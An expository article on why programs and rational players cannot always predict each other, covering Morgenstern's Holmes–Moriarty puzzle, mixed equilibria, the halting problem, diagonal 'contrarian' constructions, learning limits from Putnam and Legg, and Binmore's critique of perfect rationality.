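# Computability limits on agents that predict each other's choices

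## What does it mean for two agents to predict each other?

Game theory studies situations in which an agent's result depends on other agents' choices as well as its own. It helps an agent to predict the others, who are usually trying to predict it too. With two agents, the predictions are circular, because each agent's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. By the 1920s, economists were asking whether both agents can predict correctly and still choose well given their predictions. Parts of the answer come from computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot work out.

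The economist Oskar Morgenstern posed the problem through a Sherlock Holmes story. *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games* (Sakai 2021) traces the example from Morgenstern's 1928 book on economic forecasting, through a 1935 article on perfect foresight, to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, his 1944 book with the mathematician John von Neumann. Holmes leaves London on the train for Dover, where he can cross to the Continent, and at the station he sees his enemy Professor Moriarty. He expects Moriarty to hire a faster special train and catch him at Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way. In Conan Doyle's story this works. Morgenstern asked what would have happened if Moriarty had been clever enough to foresee this. Moriarty would have stopped at Canterbury too. But Holmes could have foreseen that and stayed on to Dover, and Moriarty could have foreseen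 that as well. This reasoning can continue without end, because each further step of foresight reverses the previous conclusion.

Morgenstern was criticizing economic accounts of general equilibrium, the state in which all markets balance at once. These accounts relied on the assumption that agents have perfect foresight. He argued that this assumption leads to paradox when two agents have such foresight and each acts on what it foresees the other doing. Economists turned his argument into a formal proof only decades later.

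### Two games

Matching Pennies keeps only the circular reasoning from the Holmes story. Two players, a matcher and a mismatcher, each secretly choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the choices agree and loses 1 to the mismatcher if they differ. Moriarty is the matcher and Holmes is the mismatcher.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. The game is usually credited, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in 1950. The payoffs can be any numbers in the right order. A common choice, used for instance in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, is 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table lists the agent's payoff first and that of its counterpart, the other player, second.

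| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history of play. In a game played only once there is no history, so "defect" is already a complete strategy. In a repeated game, a strategy can respond to earlier moves. For example, the strategy called "grim" cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects.

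A best response is a strategy that earns the most given what the counterpart does, or given a belief about what it will do. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is always the best response, since it earns 5 instead of 3 if the counterpart cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the counterpart defects. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, and the players can find it without predicting each other, although both would prefer the 3 they get from mutual cooperation.

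Matching Pennies, by contrast, has no equilibrium in definite choices, because whoever lost would have done better by switching. The players need mixed strategies, which leave the choice to chance with fixed probabilities. Suppose the mismatcher plays heads with probability q. The matcher's expected payoff is then q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Heads is better when q is above one half and tails when it is below, so the matcher can exploit any q except one half. The same holds with the roles reversed, so in equilibrium both players toss a fair coin, and each has an expected payoff of 0. Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

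### Why the mixed equilibrium does not settle the matter

Von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the Holmes case this way. Carter (1988) reproduces their payoffs in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. Moriarty gets 100 if he catches Holmes at either station, 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, and −50 if Holmes reaches Dover without him and escapes abroad. Holmes's payoff is the negative of Moriarty's in each case.

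Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* goes through the calculation. Let Holmes travel to Dover with probability p. If Moriarty goes to Dover, Holmes expects −100p. If Moriarty stops at Canterbury, Holmes expects 50p − 100(1 − p), or 150p − 100. Holmes protects himself best by making the two equal, which gives p = 0.4. He then expects −40 wherever Moriarty goes. With a fair coin, he would expect −50 against a Moriarty who always went to Dover. By the same reasoning, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6. Multiplying the probabilities shows that Holmes dies in 48% of cases, gets away at Canterbury in 36% and reaches the Continent in 16%.

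In a footnote, von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when the train pulls out. Carter objects that this confuses the odds before the journey with its outcome, in which Holmes either lives or dies. The distinction matters because the equilibrium lets each man work out the odds but not which station the other will choose, and Morgenstern's original puzzle was about foreseeing the station. The solution removes the contradiction by no longer assuming that either man has that foresight.

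A player also has little reason to stick to the mix. Against Moriarty's 60/40, both stations give Holmes an expected payoff of −40, so if his die picks Canterbury he loses nothing by going to Dover instead. It is hard to say why a player should follow the random device once it has picked an option, a point that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* takes from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook. But if Holmes ignores the die in a way that Moriarty can anticipate, Moriarty can exploit it.

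A harder problem is how each player comes to know the other's probabilities. The pair of strategies is a fixed point, a prediction that stays true after the agents have reacted to it. Nash's theorem guarantees that fixed points exist, but it doesn't give the players a way to find one or to know that they have both found the same one. The standard conditions that guarantee a mixed equilibrium between two players include each knowing what the other believes, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges a requirement of this kind implausibly strong. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so players might reach an equilibrium some other way, though Nash's theorem doesn't show how.

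A computer program with no source of chance, such as a die, has to calculate its "random" choice, so another agent that can repeat the calculation would know the result in advance.

### Four meanings of "predict"

Part of the trouble is that Morgenstern and the mixed equilibrium deal in different kinds of prediction, and there are at least two more.

An exact prediction specifies the action the other agent will take, such as Canterbury or heads. This is perfect foresight as Morgenstern understood it. In Matching Pennies, the two players cannot both have such foresight and act on it, because the matcher would make the coins match and the mismatcher would make them differ.

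A probabilistic prediction is correct if it gives the right probability of each action. For a fair coin, the correct prediction is heads with probability one half, although this doesn't help anyone guess the toss. The advantage of probabilistic prediction is that both players can predict each other correctly at the same time without either having a reason to change strategy.

Predicting long-run frequencies is easier than predicting each choice. Suppose the counterpart alternates heads, tails, heads, tails. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of heads before every round gets the long-run frequency right but misses the pattern. A matcher who relied on that forecast would break even on average, while one who noticed the pattern would win every round. A refined version of this property is calibration, which requires that an event happen about a fraction p of the times the forecaster gives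 it probability p. Calibration is a weak requirement, but players who best-respond to calibrated forecasts still drift towards correlated equilibrium, a looser version of Nash equilibrium in which the players' actions may be correlated.

Conditional prediction means knowing how the counterpart would respond to each of one's own choices, including those one never makes. Suppose an agent and its counterpart have both cooperated for a thousand rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The counterpart may be playing grim, which defects forever once the agent defects, or it may cooperate no matter what. As long as the agent keeps cooperating, the two possibilities look identical, and its forecasts of the next action, the probabilities and the frequencies will all be correct. If it defected for three rounds, it would earn 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 against the unconditional cooperator but only 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 against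 grim. Cooperating for those rounds would earn 9 against either. To choose well, the agent has to know how the counterpart would respond to defection, and its record of correct predictions does not include that information.

The same gap can arise in a single round if the counterpart is also a predictor. Suppose it correctly predicts the agent's choice and cooperates exactly when it predicts that the agent will cooperate. The agent then gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, even though defecting would give it more if the counterpart's action were fixed, whichever action that was. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a reason to cooperate. Proposals for acausal trade depend on this kind of conditional prediction, because they involve agents who cannot interact but who each act for the other's benefit based on what they predict the other does.

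### Turing machines and the halting problem

How much of this an agent can obtain depends partly on what it can compute. The usual standard is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. Turing machines can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can. A function is computable if a single Turing machine halts with the right answer for every input.

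Computability is a generous standard because it sets no limit on time or memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out that some computable functions would take more memory to compute than all the atoms in the universe could supply. So if no Turing machine can compute a function, no computer that anyone could build will compute it, however fast its processor or large its memory.

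Turing's best-known negative result concerns whether a program ever finishes. For example, a short program might start from a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. The program repeats this until it reaches 1, then halts. From 6 it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 to reach 1. From 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs above 9,000 on the way. Mathematicians have checked starting numbers beyond 10²¹ and the program has halted every time, but nobody has proved that it always will. Running the program can confirm that it halts but can't confirm that it runs forever, because a run that is still going after a trillion steps might halt on the next one.

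The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Turing proved that no program can do this, although many individual cases are easy. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "heads" will halt. Turing's result matters for prediction because a counterpart may be any program at all, so a predictor trying to determine what it will choose must also handle the possibility that it never chooses.

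### Running, learning and reasoning

An agent might predict its counterpart by simulating it. People do this loosely when they imagine themselves in someone else's place, and some game theorists have tried to justify Nash equilibrium this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1996 argument by Hans Jørgen Jacobsen that a player who imagines both roles, reasons rationally in each and assumes the counterpart is like himself will settle on a choice and an expectation that together form an equilibrium. But if a game has several equilibria, two such players may settle on different ones. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a deeper objection. An agent that simulates someone who is predicting it has to predict its own choice, and Levi held that an agent cannot do that while still deliberating about the choice. A program can simulate another literally, by executing its code to find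 its exact action or running it several times on different inputs to see how it responds. If the other program does the same, each has to wait for the other to finish, and this mutual simulation never ends unless something stops it.

An agent can learn to predict its counterpart from past play without access to the counterpart's inner workings. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the central positive result in 1993. Each player starts with beliefs about the counterpart's strategy, plays a best response to them, and updates them by the rules of probability after every round. In an infinitely repeated game, such players come to forecast future play almost correctly, and their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium, even though each knows only its own payoffs and how heavily it discounts the future. The theorem requires starting beliefs that do not rule out what the counterpart actually does,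 and it is hard for both players to meet this condition at once. Real interactions may also end before either player has learned enough. Past play also covers only the situations that have come up, so after a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation a player cannot tell whether its counterpart is playing grim or cooperates unconditionally.

An agent can reason about its counterpart's code without waiting for it to run or having a record of its past choices. Suppose a program performs a calculation that might take a century, ignores the result, and cooperates. An agent that reads the last line can tell that the program will cooperate if it ever acts. To know that it will act, the agent would also need a proof that the calculation halts.

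## Why can no program predict every program that reacts to its predictions?

An agent might predict its counterpart by running its code, learning from its past play or reasoning about its source. Any method that a computer can carry out is a program, so a single argument can cover all three. Let P be a program that takes two source codes, X and Y, and prints the action that X chooses when it plays against Y. For simplicity, the only actions are heads and tails. Suppose P always halts and is always right. The diagonal argument refutes this assumption by constructing a program whose action P predicts incorrectly.

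### The contrarian program

When the contrarian program C meets a counterpart Y, it goes through three steps:

1. It obtains its own source code.
2. It runs P on C and Y to get P's prediction of C's action.
3. It plays tails if P printed heads, and heads if P printed tails.

Since P always halts, C gets past step 2 and chooses an action other than the one P printed, so P is wrong about C whatever Y is. If P instead ran forever on this pair, C would wait forever and never act, but P would never print that prediction. Giving P a third possible answer, "never acts", doesn't help, because C can play heads whenever it gets that answer. P could avoid the error by printing "don't know", but then it would not be predicting C.

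Much the same construction shows that the halting problem is unsolvable. Turing explained a proof to the computer scientist Christopher Strachey in 1953, but Strachey forgot the details. Strachey (1965), a letter to *The Computer Journal*, gives a proof a few lines long. Suppose a function T correctly returns True if a program terminates and False if it doesn't. Strachey's routine calls T on the routine itself, then loops forever if T returns True and stops if T returns False, so T is wrong about it.

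Step 1 is possible even though a program can't contain a full copy of itself plus further instructions, since it would then be longer than itself. The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that a program can still compute with its own code. His second recursion theorem takes up two lines of a short note, according to Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*. It states that for any computable procedure f that takes a program's code and an input x, some program z gives the result f(z, x) on every input x, as if z had been given its own code.

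The proof uses an operation S on programs. If t is the code of a program with two inputs, let S(t, t) be the code of the one-input program obtained by fixing t's first input as t. Let e be the code of a program that, given t and x, computes S(t, t) and then f(S(t, t), x), and let z be S(e, e). Running z on x means running e on e and x, which gives f(S(e, e), x) = f(z, x). So z reconstructs its own code from e instead of storing a copy of it. For the contrarian program, f is the procedure "run P on this code and on Y, then reverse the answer".

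### Excusing the predictor from hard cases

P still fails if it only has to be right about programs that always halt, which excludes programs that never choose an action. P must still always halt, so C always halts too. C is therefore one of the programs P has to be right about, and P is wrong about it as before.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the equivalent argument for functions on whole numbers. Suppose an always-halting program computes f(i, x), the output of the i-th always-halting program on input x. Then some program computes g(x) = f(x, x) + 1 and always halts too, so it must be the i-th always-halting program for some i. That means g(i) = f(i, i), which contradicts the definition g(i) = f(i, i) + 1. So no always-halting program can emulate all the always-halting programs.

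A program that sometimes runs forever can correctly predict X whenever X halts, by running X against Y and printing what X does. If C uses this simulator as its P, the simulator runs C, which runs the simulator, and so on without end. C never acts, so it is not one of the programs the simulator has to predict, and there is no contradiction. But an agent that has to finish predicting before it can move cannot rely on such a simulator. The economist Ken Binmore built a critique of perfect rationality on this difference between predicting a game and playing in it.

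The proof also depends on C being able to run P. Ord and Kieu point out in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that a contradiction arises only when a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function. A device more powerful than any Turing machine could predict all Turing machines, since none of them could run the device and do the opposite. But it could not predict every device as powerful as itself. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) make this point in *Reflective Oracles* about machines with a halting oracle, an imaginary component that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. Such a machine can predict any ordinary program but not, in general, another machine with the same component.

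### Forecasting probabilities instead

Nachbar (1996) shows in a footnote to *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that a predictor can also fail when it gives probabilities instead of committing to one action. He considers any rule that uses the history of play to forecast the probability p that the opponent's next move will be Left instead of Right. The opponent plays Left when p is at most 1/2 and Right when p is above 1/2. When the opponent plays Left, the true probability of Left is 1, so the forecast is off by 1 − p, which is at least 1/2. When the opponent plays Right, the true probability of Left is 0, so the forecast is off by p, which is more than 1/2. The rule is therefore wrong by at least 1/2 in every round, however long it has had to learn.

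For example, take Laplace's rule of succession, a classic way to learn a frequency. After n rounds with k Lefts, it forecasts Left with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). Nachbar's opponent would play against it like this:

| Round | Forecast of Left | Opponent's move | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Left | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | Right | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | Left | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | Right | 3/5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | Left | 1/2 |
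| 6 | 4/7 | Right | 4/7 |

The opponent just alternates, a pattern almost any other learner would detect. It doesn't need to see the forecasts, because it can compute them from the forecasting rule and the history.

Nachbar's argument also covers uncomputable rules, because an opposing strategy can be any function from histories to moves. If the rule is a program that gives its forecasts as exact fractions, the opponent is a program too. A predictor that tosses coins to choose its guess does little better, because the opponent can simulate it to estimate the odds of each guess and then play the less likely one. The predictor is then right at most about as often as it would be by guessing blindly. Randomized forecasts can still meet a weaker standard. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that they can match outcomes on average however the outcomes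 react, though the resulting equilibrium may be a poor one.

### Every predictor fails on something

These proofs show that for every predictor there is some counterpart it fails to predict. They don't show that a single counterpart makes every predictor fail, or that every pair of agents must fail to predict each other.

If a predictor always prints heads, its contrarian always plays tails, and a predictor that always prints tails gets that contrarian right every time. In general, if a predictor P always halts, so does its contrarian C, and another program can predict C by running it. That program has its own contrarian, which is a different program from C. Nachbar makes a similar point about repeated games. The limits on what players can learn to predict need not stop them from predicting the path that play actually takes, and players in a Nash equilibrium predict that path and respond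 to it optimally.

Whether an agent has a reason to be contrary depends on the game. In Matching Pennies, the mismatcher wins by doing the opposite of what the matcher expects. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a contrarian program would have to cooperate whenever P predicted defection. Defection always earns more, so the program would give up points just to make P wrong. The proof requires only that a contrarian program can exist, so it doesn't show how often a predictor will meet one.

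### Three ways for mutual prediction to go wrong

The contrarian program shows that mutual prediction can fail because no correct prediction exists. The same problem arises in Matching Pennies with definite actions, since one player always wants to switch. The problem remains even when Fallenstein and colleagues give the players unlimited computing power and full knowledge of each other's source code.

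This result depends on the reaction being abrupt. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern's pessimism about economic forecasts with a theorem. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains it with a graph. Suppose a published forecast ŷ between 0 and 1 leads to an outcome R(ŷ), also between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal where outcome equals forecast, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication. For example, if some voters move towards whoever seems to be losing, a candidate's share of the vote might be 0.66 − 0.2ŷ. A forecast of 60% then produces 54% and one of 50% produces 56%, but a forecast of 55% produces exactly 55%. Nachbar's opponent has no such point because its probability of Left is 1 for forecasts up to 1/2 and 0 for anything higher, so the graph jumps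 over the diagonal. Mixed strategies fill this gap in Matching Pennies by letting an indifferent player toss a coin.

Even where a fixed point exists, a particular method may never reach it. In one coordination game, programs A and B each score 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Each program simulates the other and copies its action. "Both play heads" is a fixed point, since neither program could score higher by switching after learning of the prediction. But the mutual simulation never ends, so neither program ever chooses. If B played heads without simulating A, A would finish its simulation and play heads too.

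Suppose that some other method avoids the loop and always delivers a prediction that both programs would confirm. It could deliver "both play heads" or "both play tails", and the payoffs favour neither. If A relies on one and B on the other, they fail to coordinate although each started from a consistent prediction. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each tosses a fair coin, but then they match only half the time. Adjusting step by step doesn't remove the arbitrariness. If A and B take turns copying each other's latest choice, they settle on the initial choice of whichever program is copied first. If they start with different actions and copy each other at the same moment, they swap forever. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes a similar dependence for forecasters who repeatedly improve a prediction while treating the outcome it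 caused as given. The fixed point they reach depends on contingent facts such as where they started. A shared convention would settle the choice between heads and tails here, but more computing power would not.

### Learners that never see the source code

Diagonal arguments also apply to a learner that has only a record of past events. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used one in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which sought rules for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam treated such a system as the design for a learning machine and argued that no learning machine could be the "cleverest possible" one.

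Sterkenburg (2017), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs the proof from two conditions on a learner. The learner should eventually detect any computable pattern, meaning that its probability for the correct next symbol rises above 1/2 and stays there. It should also be computable, so that someone could use it. Given any computable learner, one can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by computing, at each step, the learner's probability that the next symbol is 1, and writing 0 if that probability is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the learner is, but the learner never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2, so no learner can meet both conditions.

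Carnap replied that some patterns are not worth detecting. Putnam's example was a law under which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap thought no physicist would take it seriously. He would consider only laws of "finite span", in which each event depends on a fixed number of the events just before it. This reply has some force in physics, where nothing selects the pattern to defeat the learner, but much less in Matching Pennies, where the counterpart profits from choosing a pattern the learner does not look for.

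A universal learner is possible if it doesn't have to be computable. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed, among other methods, a weighted average of all computable ways of assigning probabilities to sequences. As Sterkenburg explains, this average converges to the right probabilities on every computable pattern, but no program can compute it. A similar limit applies to reasoning about programs, because "this program halts" can be expressed as a sentence of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies ways of assigning probabilities to such sentences. If every arithmetical truth must get probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can even define the probabilities. Under a weaker requirement based on what is provable, the probabilities are definable but still not computable.

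An agent might settle for predicting every counterpart up to some level of complexity. Legg (2006) works out what this requires in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* He measures the complexity of a sequence by the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and it may use unlimited time, memory and data.

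Any predictor of complexity k fails at every step on some sequence of complexity at most k + c, where c is a small constant. The program that generates this sequence contains the predictor and a few extra lines that output the opposite of each prediction. So a predictor that succeeds on all sequences of complexity up to n must have complexity of at least about n. For example, predicting every counterpart of complexity up to a million bits requires a predictor of at least about a million bits.

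Legg also proves that little more than n bits is enough. Some number h of the programs up to n bits long generate infinite sequences, and the predictor has h built in. It runs all the programs up to that length in parallel until h of them have produced enough symbols, then follows one whose output matches the observations so far. No general procedure can calculate h for every n, but h exists for each n, so a working predictor does too.

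Two agents therefore cannot both be guaranteed to predict everything up to slightly beyond the other's complexity, because each would then have to be more complex than the other. But an agent may need to predict only one counterpart, not the whole class that such a guarantee covers. Legg notes that the rule "always predict 0" eventually succeeds on a sequence of a billion random bits followed by endless zeros, although the sequence is far more complex than the rule.

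## What did Binmore's argument show about perfectly rational players?

A player can sometimes choose well without predicting its counterpart. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it can defect without any idea of what the counterpart will do. But Ken Binmore showed in his critique of perfect rationality that in most games no program, however clever, can find its best response without first working out the counterpart's choice. He was criticizing the ideal player of game theory, who makes no mistakes and can follow any chain of reasoning about other players of the same kind.

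### Reasoning and adjustment

Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, started from a disagreement among theorists over how to define equilibrium in games where a move can reveal information to the other players. He could name at least ten rival definitions, each with a serious case behind it.

Robert Rosenthal's Centipede game, which Binmore discussed, illustrates the problem. In a short version, players A and B take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. If A stops at once, both get 0. If A continues and B stops, A gets −1 and B gets 10. If B continues too, A can stop, giving each player 9, or continue, giving A 8 and B 19. A rational A would stop at that last turn. A rational B who foresees this stops the turn before, to get 10 instead of 9, and a rational A who foresees that stops immediately, to get 0 instead of −1.

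But B gets a turn only if A continues, which by this argument a rational A never does. B might then doubt that A is rational. If B thinks the chance that A will continue again is more than one in ten, B does better to continue, and A can then stop with 9. So the right first move for A depends on how B would interpret an irrational move, and a theory that describes only perfectly rational players doesn't cover that. Binmore concluded that game theory needed a model of how players reach their decisions.

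Binmore distinguished two ways of arriving at an equilibrium. In an "eductive" process, players reason their way there, each trying to work out what the others will conclude. In an "evolutive" process, they get there by adjustment, through trial and error, imitation or natural selection. Drivers who keep left because everyone around them does have reached an equilibrium without deducing it. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) similarly distinguishes people who deliberate from automata that only respond to a changing environment. Binmore's critique applies to eductive processes. Players who adjust don't have to predict anyone, although they may not reach an equilibrium.

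### Reading the counterpart's program

The second part of Binmore's paper (1988) explores what it takes to model rational players as computing machines. *Common reasoning in games* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2014) describes each player in the model as a Turing machine that tries to simulate the others' reasoning before it chooses. This leads to an infinite regress, which Binmore took as showing that "perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal".

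Rubinstein develops the idea with a game called the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to match but disagree about where.

| | Counterpart plays a | Counterpart plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent plays b | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The payoffs alone don't determine what the agent should do. If it knows that the counterpart always tries to get its own highest payoff, it should play b. If the counterpart is pushy only with players it considers weak, the agent also has to know whether the counterpart considers it weak. Binmore therefore let each player read a complete description of the other.

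This description can't be just any rule that assigns an action to each type of opponent, because there are more such rules than types. With ten types and two actions, for example, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, and the rules still outnumber the types when there are infinitely many types. Rubinstein avoids this problem by making each type a program. A program has a finite text, so another program can take it as input.

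Assuming that each player has access to the other's program is very generous. Players in an ordinary equilibrium need to know only how their counterparts behave, which they might have learned by watching. If perfect rationality fails even when players have each other's programs, the cause can't be a lack of information about each other.

The assumption also makes contrarian programs more powerful. The one described earlier was built to defeat one particular predictor, but Rubinstein describes a single program that reads and runs the code of any counterpart it meets, then returns something different from what the counterpart returns. No counterpart that tries to predict this program's output can be right.

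### What happens if a program never decides

Suppose the agent's program R runs the counterpart's program, with R as its opponent, and plays the best response to its output. If the counterpart's program does the same, neither program ever halts. A game requires every player to act, so Rubinstein gives each player a default action for cases where its program runs forever or returns something meaningless.

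With this addition, perfect rationality is possible in some games. Let both defaults in the Battle of the Sexes be b, and let R be a program that runs the counterpart's program and copies its output. If the counterpart's program returns a or b, copying it is the best response. If it never halts, neither does R, so both players default to b, which is again the best response. This holds even against a contrarian, because the contrarian and R run each other without halting and both default to b. Rubinstein shows that if the two defaults form a Nash equilibrium, each player has a program that always gives a best response. If one player defaults to a and the other to b, neither has one.

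The construction also works for one player at a time, as long as the player's default is a best response to the other player's default. If neither Holmes nor Moriarty ever reaches a decision, presumably both stay on their trains to Dover, where Moriarty catches Holmes. So Moriarty has a perfect program, which runs Holmes's program and goes to whichever station it returns. Holmes can't have a perfect program, because every program he could use without randomizing takes him to the same station as this Moriarty, and he would have done better at the other.

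These successes depend on some way of assigning an action to a program whose calculation never ends. A referee could do this for every pair of programs only by solving the halting problem. A real game might set a deadline instead, but a counterpart could then answer just before time runs out, leaving R too little time to finish simulating it.

In other games the defaults don't help. In Rubinstein's example, the agent has three actions and the counterpart has two, and b is the default for both.

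| | Counterpart plays a | Counterpart plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Agent plays b | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent plays c | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

The agent's best response to a is a, and its best response to b is c. A counterpart can run the agent's program, then play b if the program returns a, and a if it returns c. Either way, the agent has made the wrong choice. If the agent's program never halts, the counterpart's doesn't either, and both default to b. The agent then earns 0, when it would have earned 2 by playing c. So no program for the agent responds optimally to every counterpart, even though both playing a is an equilibrium that gives each player its highest possible payoff.

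### Programs that must reach a decision

A perfect program that always halts can exist in very few games. Luca Anderlini developed Binmore's model in *Some Notes on Church's Thesis and the Theory of Games* (1990) and proved that no Turing machine always plays correctly given its opponent's choice. Roger Koppl and Barkley Rosser applied the reasoning to Morgenstern's original example, Holmes and Moriarty, in *All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind* (2002).

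Let R(Q) be the action that program R returns when it reads the code of program Q, and let b(x) be the best response to action x. A perfect program R always halts, and R(Q) = b(Q(R)) for every Q that halts against it. For Holmes, b(Dover) is Canterbury and b(Canterbury) is Dover, so b has no fixed point, meaning that no station is the best response to itself. If Moriarty uses a copy of Holmes's perfect program, then Q is R and the condition becomes R(R) = b(R(R)). This requires R to return a station that is the best response to itself, so no perfect program exists.

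Playing against a copy causes no contradiction for Moriarty, because he wants to be where Holmes is. For him b(x) = x, so every station is a fixed point. But a different opponent does cause a contradiction. Let g be the function that swaps the two stations, and suppose Holmes uses a program Q that runs Moriarty's program R against Q and then applies g to the result. To play perfectly, Moriarty would need R(Q) = b(g(R(Q))). Since b changes nothing and g swaps the stations, R would again have to return a station other than the one it returns.

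The same trick works in larger games if, for each action x that R might return, the counterpart has an action g(x) against which x is not a best response. This condition holds unless one of R's actions is a best response to everything the counterpart can do, as defection is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In any other game with finitely many actions, no program that always halts can respond optimally to every program that halts against it. Moriarty's perfect program in the version with defaults is not a counterexample, because it doesn't always halt.

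### Restricting the opponents

All these proofs rely on opponents constructed to produce a contradiction. Suppose instead that the only programs allowed are optimizers, which respond optimally to each other. If two optimizers both halt, their actions form a Nash equilibrium by definition. This removes the contradiction in games that have an equilibrium without randomization. Matching Pennies has no such equilibrium, so two deterministic programs still can't both be optimizers in it. The definition of an optimizer is also circular, because whether a program qualifies depends on which opponents it must respond to optimally, and those opponents must be optimizers too.

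Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, considered two agents who choose by computable algorithms and know each other's algorithms. He showed that they can act rationally without contradiction if their games come from a natural class of solvable games and their opponents also use rational algorithms. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rationality is possible on many different domains, each consisting of some games and some opposing algorithms, but each domain needs its own solution algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them.

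For example, in the Battle of the Sexes, one simple program might always play a and another always play b. Each responds optimally to copies of itself, so each is rational on its own small domain, but if the two meet, both get 0. A more flexible program could read its counterpart's code, check for either of these programs, and play the same action as the one it finds. It would be rational on a larger domain. But two flexible programs that met would find neither, so they would need a further rule for that case. One programmer could add "play a", and another could just as reasonably add "play b".

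Whether Canning's restriction rescues rationality depends on the game. In Rubinstein's game with three actions it largely does, because the counterpart earns more from a than from b whatever the agent does. An agent that can count on the counterpart to notice this should play a, for a payoff of 3. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players still face the problem of choosing the same domain. Each can be rational on some domain and still fail to coordinate with the other, and the payoffs give them no reason to pick the same one.

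In one class of games, limits on computation help to settle this choice. Anderlini (1995), in *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games*, studied games in which a single outcome is best for both players. For example, the players might get 2 each if both play heads and 1 each if both play tails. The players may exchange messages freely before they choose, their strategies must be computable, and each allows for small computable disturbances in how the other plays. Under these conditions, the only equilibrium payoffs are those of the best outcome. The Battle of the Sexes is not in this class, because each player prefers a different equilibrium.

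A player also needs a way to tell whether its counterpart belongs to the right domain. A program can recognize an exact copy of itself, since it can obtain its own code and compare the two texts. But two programs with different texts may behave identically on every input, and *Can a Turing Player identify itself?* shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether they do. A domain defined by the text of programs is therefore easy to check, but it leaves out counterparts that would have behaved the same way. Defining the domain by behaviour would include them, but the player would in general have to assume that a counterpart belongs without being able to verify it.

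### Was perfection a fair demand?

It seems harsh to call a player less than rational because some conceivable program could outwit it. In Rubinstein's three-action game, the program that defeats the agent lowers its own payoff by doing so. When the agent plays a, this program plays b and gets 2, although it could have had 3. Few counterparts would have a reason to run it. This defence of the agent's rationality is weaker for Holmes and Moriarty, because each gains by defeating the other's predictions and should therefore expect an opponent who tries to.

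A player can do reasonably well without being perfect. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's mixed strategy gives Holmes the same expected payoff, −40, against every possible Moriarty, without his having to read anyone's program. It is not always a best response, because against a Moriarty who always goes to Dover, Holmes could get 0 by getting off at Canterbury. But for a strategy that has to face every kind of opponent, a guaranteed payoff may be a more sensible goal than always being a best response.

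The Prisoner's Dilemma raises a different doubt: whether perfection in Binmore's sense is worth having. A program can be perfect there just by always defecting. Another program could cooperate if its counterpart's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate and get 3 each. Any other program that meets it faces defection and gets at most 1, so the best response to this program is to submit it too.

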